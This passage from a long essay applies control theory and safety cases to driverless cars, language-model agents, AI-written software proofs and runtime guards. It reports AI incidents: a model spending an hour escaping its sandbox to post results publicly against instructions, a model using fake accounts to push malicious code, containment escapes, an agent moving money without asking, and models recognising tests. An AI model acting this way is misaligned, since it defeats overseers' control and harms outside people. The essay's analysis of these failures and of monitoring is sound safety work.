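Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a fleet that has driven T miles without a failure a 10 in 11 chance of driving another T/10 miles without one, if we know nothing else about it. The chance of completing ten such steps without a failure is one in two, the same as if the fleet drove the whole extra distance at once. Small steps help if the company watches closely and stops expanding at the first sign of trouble, when fewer people are exposed, but they do not by themselves make the software safer.

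Waymo also says that it uses acceptance criteria and a safety case, not crash statistics, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It treats crash data collected after release as a check on that process. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of updates, because evidence about a release process can carry over to a new version even when miles driven by the old one do not.

But evidence about a process builds up slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of it succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe releases, that is 21 in 22, or about 95%. Greater confidence has to come from knowing how the company finds faults and checks its repairs, so it matters whether the school-bus remedy worked.

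Waiting for certainty also does harm, because human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that society could accept a looser requirement early in a system's life, as long as people treated this as a political decision about acceptable risk and did not claim more than the technical evidence could prove.

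## Language-model agents and the safety cases of AI companies

A driverless car does one job, and people agree on what counts as a crash. A language-model agent may repair software and then pay invoices, and each task can cause harm in different ways. The companies that build these agents have only begun to write safety cases for them, and nobody has a stability theory for such agents.

### An agent as a feedback controller

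A language-model agent acts through tools, such as a command line or an email account, and the software that runs it adds each result to the text the model reads next. An agent repairing a program edits a file, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again. The model and the software around it are the controller, the files are the plant, and the number of failing tests is the error.

Delay affects this loop as it affects a governor. Suppose an agent manages the servers behind a website. Once a minute it orders as many servers as its reading shows are missing, or cancels any surplus, but the reading is a minute old. If 10 servers are missing at the start, the website keeps swinging between 10 too few and 10 too many, as the delayed governor's error did at k = 1. A language model has an advantage here because it can allow for its earlier orders, which are still in the text it reads.

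That memory can also cause harm. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had models write Twitter posts and then improve their own earlier posts over several rounds. The posts became more engaging and more toxic, although nobody had asked for toxicity. In another example, an agent has to pay a bill from an account with too little money. After getting an error message, it moves money from a different account without asking. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, stayed the same throughout. The harm came from repeated attempts to do better, so a test that checked only one response to each request would have missed it.

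OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar failures in a model that can work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post a benchmark's results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model made the submission after spending an hour getting past its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to prevent this. Earlier models had given up. The outcome was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. By the time the company closed the submission, soon after it was made, other competitors had already seen it. Several later records built on it, including one from an agent running a model made by Anthropic.

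OpenAI concluded that approving an agent's actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence does something nobody would approve. ACAS Xu had the same problem, with advisories that each seemed reasonable but still ended in a collision. OpenAI paused the model and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. The replay is good evidence of how the safeguards handle failures OpenAI already knew about, but much weaker evidence of how they would handle new kinds.

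### OpenAI's layers of protection

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement-learning runs continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

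OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It sets out several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another should prevent or at least reveal the harm. One layer is alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the weight given to each layer changes as a model moves towards release, and the model must pass a safety review before each move.

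| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, inside sandboxes | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in real work, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment, programs that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, blocking programs, and investigation after the event |

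OpenAI says that during research it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It therefore trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a central control system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Those 35 seconds are one part of the delay in the loop. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reported that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. An agent that acts once every five seconds would take 7 actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has also set 10,000 agents to work together on one mathematics problem. At the same pace, a group of that size would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds.

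OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, which removes the slowest step in stopping the job. The halt does not depend on the programs that individual researchers write, and output also stops if the control system fails. A boiler's relief valve must likewise be independent of the boiler's controller. But a fast halt does nothing about behaviour that the monitors don't detect, and evidence that the monitors work has to come from tests and experience.

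### Anthropic's eight claims

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is closer in form to a safety case. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.

The most ambitious claim is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment in a model is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four supports for it: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each support alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose each would miss a severe flaw 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all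 four would miss it 0.8% of the time. But if all four rely on how models behave under test, a flaw that stays hidden in tests could be missed by all of them at once, and the figure could be as high as 30%.

Events have already changed the overall rating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%) the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). With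 so few runs, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

For the next model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. A safety claim deserves more trust if it is weakened in response to bad evidence. But neither rating comes with a probability, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the estimate changed.

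Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in November for Mythos 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, tentatively agrees with the rating, but he complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then judges informally, based on "vibes", whether the model has crossed a threshold. Comparison with earlier systems does not provide a firm threshold either, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the baseline system often has no formal safety certificate itself.

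Outside review is still limited. The evaluation group METR examined the August argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which the reviewers call relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

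### Tests that a model may recognise

Bench tests of a governor can mislead its maker only if the bench differs from actual use in ways an engineer can measure, such as a slower linkage or a heavier load. Tests of a language model can also mislead because the model's input may contain signs that it is being tested, and it could behave differently in response.

A language model can behave differently under test without anyone programming it to, whereas conventional controllers have done so only because engineers programmed them to. Until 2015, for example, the software in many Volkswagen diesel cars detected the official emissions test and limited pollution properly only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road.

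cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects Anthropic's figures. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

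Suppose, as the worst case, that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and never suspects one in real work. Then only the test runs in which it didn't suspect a test are evidence about real work. The table applies the rule of three to 1,000 test runs with no failures.

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Runs that count | Failure rate in real work that the tests cannot rule out (95% confidence) |
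|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 43% | 570 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | any |

More tests of the same kind hardly help when the share is high. If it is 90%, a conclusion that would otherwise require 1,000 clean runs would require 10,000.

The worst case may be far from the truth. A model's suspicion that it is being tested can change a choice without making it safer or more dangerous. If the model suspects tests just as often in real work, the tests are representative, so Anthropic's 43% is hard to interpret without the same figure for ordinary use. Suspicion might even make behaviour worse if the model thinks the people in a scenario are simulated. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic says little about how much this suspicion changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

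In the most encouraging recent result, models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-up tests of the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they are better at recognizing tests. Repeating the tests cannot settle the disagreement, since both explanations predict the same results. Testers would need to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, or compare the results with records of real use. OpenAI does some of the second by replaying employees' past coding sessions, and it also monitors its models during real work.

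### What a stability theorem would need

Maxwell could analyse Jenkin's governor because he knew which quantities described it, had equations for how they changed, and could say what a good governor does. All three are harder to provide for a language-model agent.

While an agent is working, its weights are fixed, and its state consists of the text it has accumulated and everything its tools can alter. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces and room for 200,000 of them, there are 10^1,000,000 possible texts. Proofs for pendulums and drones can cover infinitely many states because nearby states behave similarly, which lets a verifier bound the behavior of a whole range of states at once. This assumption can fail for text, since adding the word "not" to an instruction changes the text very little but reverses what the agent should do.

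A theorem also needs a model of the plant, the system being controlled. For a language-model agent, that includes users who change their minds, websites that anyone can edit, and other agents. Leaving some of these out of the model would repeat the mistake that Rohrs exposed in adaptive control. A verifier could instead allow for every possible input from the outside world, but an agent that is useful when its information is true will seldom be safe whatever false statements it reads.

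An agent's specification also differs from a pendulum's. A pendulum should end up upright, but most of an agent's tasks have no resting point to return to. Many requirements for agents are rules that must hold at every moment, such as "make no payment without approval". A small program between the agent and the bank can enforce that rule whatever the model does, but nobody knows how to write such a program for "do not mislead the user".

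A theorem about something narrower is easier to imagine. Suppose an agent makes 0.02 new mistakes per step on average. At each step it also repairs a share c of the mistakes still open, while each open mistake leads to 0.05 further ones. Then

open mistakes next = (1 − c + 0.05) × open mistakes now + 0.02.

The number settles if c is above 0.05 and keeps growing if c is below it.

| Share repaired per step | Open mistakes after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
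|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 7% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 42,000 |

The last figure means that the work has failed long before that point and the equation no longer applies. A 100-step test would show that the third agent is worse than the others, but a tester might well accept three or four mistakes.

To use such a result, someone would have to measure c and show that it stays above the limit. But c probably depends on the setting, and long tasks may lower it, since the OpenAI model that worked alone for long periods became worse at remembering its instructions as it went on. Assuming a constant c is therefore optimistic. Maxwell made a similar simplification when he treated friction as a straight line, but he had a reason to think the line was accurate near the target.

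### Control theory for language models

Several researchers want to apply control theory more directly to alignment. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research relies too much on observations of particular models and should adopt the formal methods of control. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training to law and society, so that researchers can say where each safeguard acts and what it assumes about the layers below.

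His worked example, which he calls a toy model, treats training as the plant. The weights w change by a correction u and some random noise ξ, and a score y measures behaviour, for instance how toxic the model's output is:

next w = w − u + ξ,  y = c·w + noise.

Here c is a list of known numbers, one per weight, that converts the weights into a score. Standard control methods then calculate the corrections that bring the weights close to a target w* with the smallest penalty.

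For a real model, c and w* are hard to determine. Nobody knows which weights would make a model trustworthy, and anyone who did could install them directly. The score is also not a fixed sum of the weights. Even with a single weight, a mistake about c can make the method fail. If each correction aims to remove a fraction k of the error in the score, the error shrinks only when k times the ratio of the true c to the assumed one lies between 0 and 2, which is the same condition as for the governor. If the assumed c has the wrong sign, every correction increases the error. Perrier also suggests using LQG, the method whose margins Doyle showed could be arbitrarily small.

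Perrier reasonably argues, against those who call formal control infeasible for such systems, that control theory can give probabilistic bounds where certainty is out of reach. The layers are useful even without a theorem. For instance, they show that a guarantee about a model's outputs has to allow for both randomness in the outputs and uncertainty about what training produced.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, are more cautious about borrowing from control theory. They point out that the field developed around explicit equations, which learned systems lack, and that "stability" already has two meanings. Some machine-learning researchers call a model stable if it still works when the data change, while control engineers call a system stable if disturbances die away over time. An image classifier can be stable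 in the first sense, but the second applies only if its answers affect its later inputs. Ullrich and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into static, non-stationary and dynamic ones and defining stability, robustness and sensitivity for each.

Agreeing on terms is useful because readers can easily mistake a safety case that establishes one kind of stability for one that establishes the other. The proposal fits agents less well where Ullrich and colleagues contrast control systems, which influence their surroundings, with AI systems, which are mostly exposed to them. An agent that sends emails and edits files influences its surroundings, so it belongs with the control systems.

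*When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), describes training from human feedback as a control loop in which the model is the plant, people's preferences are the signal and the learning method is the controller. Such training resembles integral action, because the weights accumulate past corrections. Integral action removes any lasting error in what the sensor measures, so if the sensor is a reward model that scores flattery slightly too high, training will persistently push the model toward flattery.

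The survey by Nosrati and colleagues also covers attempts to treat the inside of a language model as a dynamical system and prove that its internal signals stay bounded. This is real stability theory, and it can rule out some kinds of malfunction. It has little to do with most of the harms in the companies' risk reports, because a model whose signals stay bounded can still write an email that leaks a password. Nosrati and colleagues hope for models "as trustworthy and robust as their electromechanical counterparts", but that is a goal for future research.

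### Whether trial and error can continue

Without a theorem, companies learn mainly by releasing models and watching what happens. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents this as a principle, "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". In July 2026, after its long-running model misbehaved, OpenAI argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so the company needs limited releases it can pause or reverse.

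Aviation is the best precedent for this view. Aircraft makers spent many decades on the kind of gradual improvement that Littlewood and Strigini accept as a route to very high reliability, and crashes taught them a great deal. After a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, engineers made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause, and the fleet returned to service in March. Another broke up 16 days later. Investigators then submerged a Comet's fuselage in a tank and varied the pressure until the cabin burst, which revealed metal fatigue. Later airliners were safer as a result. But this way of learning worked only because investigators could find the cause and the world survived both crashes.

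OpenAI's experience in 2026 follows a similar pattern, though with much less harm so far. In July, one of its models escaped containment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", brought in outside investigators and tightened its controls. Containment failed again in September, when a different model reached the internet, but the monitors detected it within 15 minutes and the damage was small.

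Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that developers will at some point run a system capable enough that a serious failure would kill everyone or permanently prevent correction. All their evidence about how it will behave then will come from weaker systems, or from the same system when it could not have caused such a failure. If its behaviour changes once it can, earlier trials will not have tested for that change, and a serious failure would leave no chance to run more. A model that recognises tests makes this worry more concrete, because it could behave differently when it has a real opportunity to cause such a failure, which nobody can simulate convincingly.

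The disagreement is largely about whether survivable failures resemble unsurvivable ones. Suppose the first release of a powerful system carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster beyond repair. If that chance stays the same, 40 releases carry a total risk of about 18%. If developers learn enough from smaller failures to halve it each time, the total never exceeds 1%. If each release is much more capable than the last, the chance may rise despite what they learn. The incidents of 2026 support the optimists to the extent that models misbehaved visibly before they could do great damage, but the incidents cannot show that a more capable model would also fail visibly.

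Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats, and lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Separating the threats is sensible, because a company can reasonably learn by trial where it can detect a failure and undo it. Where it cannot do both, the safety claim needs support before the first attempt, and smaller-scale trial and error is useful only while containment holds. It is also easier to prove things about containment than about a language model, because a sandbox is ordinary software with explicitly written rules.

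## Software libraries proved free of crashes with AI

Until recently, proving things about ordinary software took experts years, so almost nobody did it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The theorems rule out crashes in the compiled code, but a library that doesn't crash can still give wrong answers.

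### From a random test to a theorem

The theorems began as fuzz tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source software. Each test has a harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library. The harness for an image library, for example, might pass the bytes to the function that opens a picture.

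Fuzzing can miss rare faults. If a program crashes only when eight particular bytes appear at the start of the input, a fuzzer trying a million random inputs a second would take nearly 600,000 years on average to hit them. Modern fuzzers do better because they keep and vary the inputs that reach new parts of the code, but a long run without a crash still leaves almost every input untried.

Anthropic and Theorem replaced the search with a proof:

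1. They converted each harness automatically into a formal statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives its content. For every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for the data) or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers built in).
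2. They worked with the program as compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. A mathematical model treats each instruction as a rule that turns one state of the machine, meaning the contents of its registers and memory, into the next.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement in the language of Rocq, a program for checking proofs.
4. Rocq accepted the proof or rejected it.

The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, but one argument can cover them all. Suppose a small program reads the first byte of its input as a number n, from 0 to 255. It stops if n is above 100, and otherwise copies the next n bytes into a space with room for 100. Let i be the number of bytes copied so far. Each time the program checks whether to copy another byte, i ≤ n ≤ 100. This holds at the start, when i is 0. It continues to hold because the program copies a byte only if i is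 less than n, and each copy raises i by one. Every byte therefore lands inside the space.

Programmers call such a condition an invariant. It serves the same purpose as the region where a Lyapunov function stays below ρ, since a system that starts inside cannot leave. The proof must also show that the program finishes. The quantity n − i is a whole number that falls by one with each copy and cannot go below zero, so the copying must end.

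If the programmer had typed 110 instead of 100, the argument would fail at n = 101, and any long enough input starting with that number would overflow the space. The proof must also cover inputs that contain fewer bytes than the stated n, which would make the program read whatever lies next in memory. The Heartbleed bug of 2014, which exposed passwords and keys on web servers, was a missing check of this kind. This reasoning is simple, but a real proof has to repeat it for every memory access in thousands of instructions.

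### What Claude produced

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Reading all 180 million lines at one per second, without stopping, would take almost six years.

Nobody has to read the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, had argued that proofs suit language models unusually well, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely. People can therefore trust a proof from an untrustworthy author, including an AI model. The remaining danger is a flaw in the checker. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes that people discussing new proofs in Lean, a similar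 system, now consider whether a model might have exploited such a flaw.

Attempting the proofs also uncovered bugs, because an argument like the one above fails at the instruction that can go wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could overflow a buffer.

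Two further results went beyond ruling out crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote a new interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof doesn't show that the description matches the Python people use, so the researchers tested this by running more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET says were known edge cases.

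### Earlier proofs by hand

The best-known older example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its proof took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). CompCert, another older example, is a compiler proved to produce machine code that behaves as the original program should. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the proof's length.

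| Software | Author of the proof | What the proof establishes | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | People | The code does what its specification requires | 23 per line of C |
| CompCert | People | Translation preserves the program's behaviour | 8 per line of the compiler |
| A typical program in the 2026 study | Claude | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 33 per machine instruction |

At seL4's pace of 10,000 lines of proof per person per year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates Claude's achievement, because its proofs may be wordier and most of them establish much less. For example, a kernel that ignored every request and exited normally would pass a no-crash test but fail to meet seL4's specification.

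DARPA, the US defence research agency, put seL4 into aircraft through its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A team of attackers hired by DARPA took over the original quadcopter but failed against the rebuilt one, even with its source code. On the helicopter, DARPA let them start from inside a compartment running ordinary Linux, and they still could not reach the flight controls.

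The engineers' proof covered only the kernel that separated the compartments. They wrote the critical parts in languages that prevent memory errors and left the Linux compartment unverified. The attackers' failure is evidence from a test, so its strength depends on how skilled those attackers were. It is also evidence only about security. The engineers still needed control theory to determine whether the autopilot's gains suited the aircraft.

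### What the theorems leave out

The no-crash theorems cover 239 entry points, about two per library. A library may offer hundreds of functions, and the theorems give an application no guarantee for any function that the harness never runs. The 64 MB limit matters less for a library that reads web addresses than for one that reads video.

The processor model is a more serious restriction, because most servers and laptops use x86 chips and most phones use ARM. Compiling the same source code for x86 produces a different program, and the compiler may introduce different mistakes. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, however, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a proof covering an entire 64-bit x86 program running under Linux. Leip believes it is the first such proof published, and says that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

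OpenNET also lists multithreading, libraries loaded at run time and hardware faults as risks outside the model. Keles adds that the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are large and need checking themselves. A different proof, of a zlib written in Lean, similarly did not cover the Lean runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed the program and found a buffer overflow in that runtime, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

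Plenty of bad software never crashes. A login page that accepts every password runs without crashing. A digital version of the delayed governor at k = 1.5 would too, since its program is just one multiplication and one subtraction, but its engine would shake itself to pieces. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs, behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and says they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

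### Whether specification is now the hard part

In the late 1970s the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that program proofs would never earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. They said that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it and build on it, and that nobody would do this with thousands of dull lines about a program. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding, which produces programs that people don't fully understand and makes proofs easier to produce.

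An automatic checker largely answers the old objection as it applies to the proof, but somebody still has to read the statement being proved and agree with it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has therefore moved to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells this expertise, but their examples are hard to dismiss.

In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a method called Raft to keep data consistent across several servers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

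A false claim can also become a theorem when it is formalised. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the wrong value, 51, and asked it to formalise the step. It wrote a version in which x had to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, including that 3ˣ⁺² is 51. The checker would therefore correctly accept a proof of this version. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an agent that got 89.5% of its graduate-level statements to compile, although only 60.5% were faithful to the original. They warn that rewarding an agent for finishing proofs encourages it to weaken the statement.

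Anthropic and Theorem's method avoids much of this. It starts from the compiled program and existing tests, so no AI model has to paraphrase the source code or invent the goal. But that works only because "does not crash" means nearly the same thing for every program. To check richer properties, someone has to know what the program is for. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an AI agent infer properties from the names and documentation of functions, then test them. They reviewed 50 of its bug reports by hand and found that 56% were valid. In another report, the agent flagged a function for the date of Easter because it sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function handles more than one calendar.

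The bottleneck has moved furthest for software whose intended behaviour nobody has written down. The zlib proof could rely on a published standard, and Keles expects databases to be easier to verify than user interfaces for the same reason. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties that were proved. He points out that seL4 and CompCert had bugs even after years of scrutiny by other experts. His rough guess is that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software a thousandfold, far more than such experts could review.

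### The code around an AI model

Proving that a feedback controller's software cannot crash can matter a great deal. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space reserved for it, which made the guidance computers shut down. The code came from Ariane 4, where the number had stayed small. A proof covering every value the number could take would have exposed the fault, but one that assumed Ariane 4's flight path would have succeeded without preventing the loss.

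Judging by the October proofs, some parts of an AI controller are much better candidates for proof than others, and the most promising are the ordinary programs around the model. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) describes formal methods as a possible way to guarantee boundaries on AI systems whose own behaviour is not deterministic. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a RAND study from June 2026 examines whether such methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

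| Part | A property someone could state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads files and images | No crash on any input up to a given size | Little beyond what Claude has already done |
| Sandbox | The model's programs cannot reach the network | Needs an accurate model of the operating system |
| Payment gate | No payment without a recorded approval | A person may approve something misleading |
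| Software that spreads work over many chips | Each user gets results from their own data only | Many threads and specialised processors |
| The model's weights | None for "does not mislead the user" | Nobody can define the property exactly |

Even a perfect sandbox enforces only the rules people give it. Claude Mythos 5 didn't need a bug to reach real organisations during AISI's hacking exercise, because internet access was on. A correct proof that the sandbox's code had no memory errors would not have prevented this. Such a proof could help against a model that spends an hour looking for a way past its restrictions, as an OpenAI model did.

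Engineers might one day prove that the software running a language model carries out every multiplication exactly as written. That theorem would hold for both a model that helps its users and one that deceives them, because the two can run on identical code and differ only in their learned weights. Researchers could state properties of the ACAS Xu networks because each input was a quantity with a known meaning, such as the distance to another aircraft. A language model's input is text, and no one has written a formula that picks out the texts to which an honest answer would be "no".

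## Safeguarded AI and the proposal to verify a guard around the AI

A requirement such as "stop before the wall" is easy to put into numbers, though nobody can write a formula for honesty. For requirements like the first, engineers can leave a complex controller unproved and add a runtime guard that overrides it when necessary. The proof then has to cover only the guard and the machine. Some fighter aircraft already carry guards of this kind. Several AI researchers want to use them with much more capable AI systems, and a £59 million British programme set out to show how.

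### When a guard must act

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes respond and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while they slow it. The guard must therefore start braking at least 50 metres from the lorry.

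Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, separate states that break no rule from the smaller set of states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. To keep a car out of such states, a guard needs:

- a safe region, here every combination of speed and distance that leaves room to stop;
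- a trusted fallback, here full braking;
- a switching rule that calls on the fallback while it can still work.

The proof for the car is that its distance to the lorry and its remaining stopping distance, v²/(2 × 5), both shrink at the car's speed v during braking. The difference between them therefore stays constant, so a car that has enough room when the brakes respond has enough room until it stops.

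This argument doesn't depend on any facts about the learned controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change that controller. For example, a proof about a driverless car's brakes would still hold after a software update, even though the update weakens the evidence from the car's earlier miles.

The switching rule still has to allow for the worst command the controller could give. If the car keeps accelerating at 3 m/s² from when the guard steps in until the brakes respond, it needs about 57 metres to stop instead of 50. The rule also depends on the figures for the brakes.

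| Actual braking | Actual reaction time | Distance needed from 20 m/s | Outcome if the guard acts at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 0.5 s | 50 m | Stops at the lorry |
| 5 m/s² | 1 s | 60 m | Hits it at 10 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² (slippery road) | 0.5 s | 90 m | Hits it at 14 m/s |

One formula describes the safe region for a car. If a machine's motion is more complicated, engineers can define the region with a Lyapunov function for the fallback controller. Or the guard can repeatedly simulate the fallback from the machine's current state and check that the machine ends in a state known to be safe, such as parked for a car or circling at a safe height for an aircraft.

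### Simplex

The standard design for such guards is the Simplex architecture, which combines an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about twenty years earlier. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical machines and for updating the machines' control software while they were running. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, argued that reliability depends less on having several different designs than on having one simple, reliable core, as Foo explains in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

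A guard can also be too cautious. If engineers assume that every road is slippery, the guard will brake 90 metres from an obstacle even on dry tarmac, leaving little use for the learned controller's skill. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this excess caution for mobile robots by recalculating the safe region as conditions change and choosing among several fallback controllers. Their guard kept the system safe when they introduced faults and when a network trained to imitate examples did the steering.

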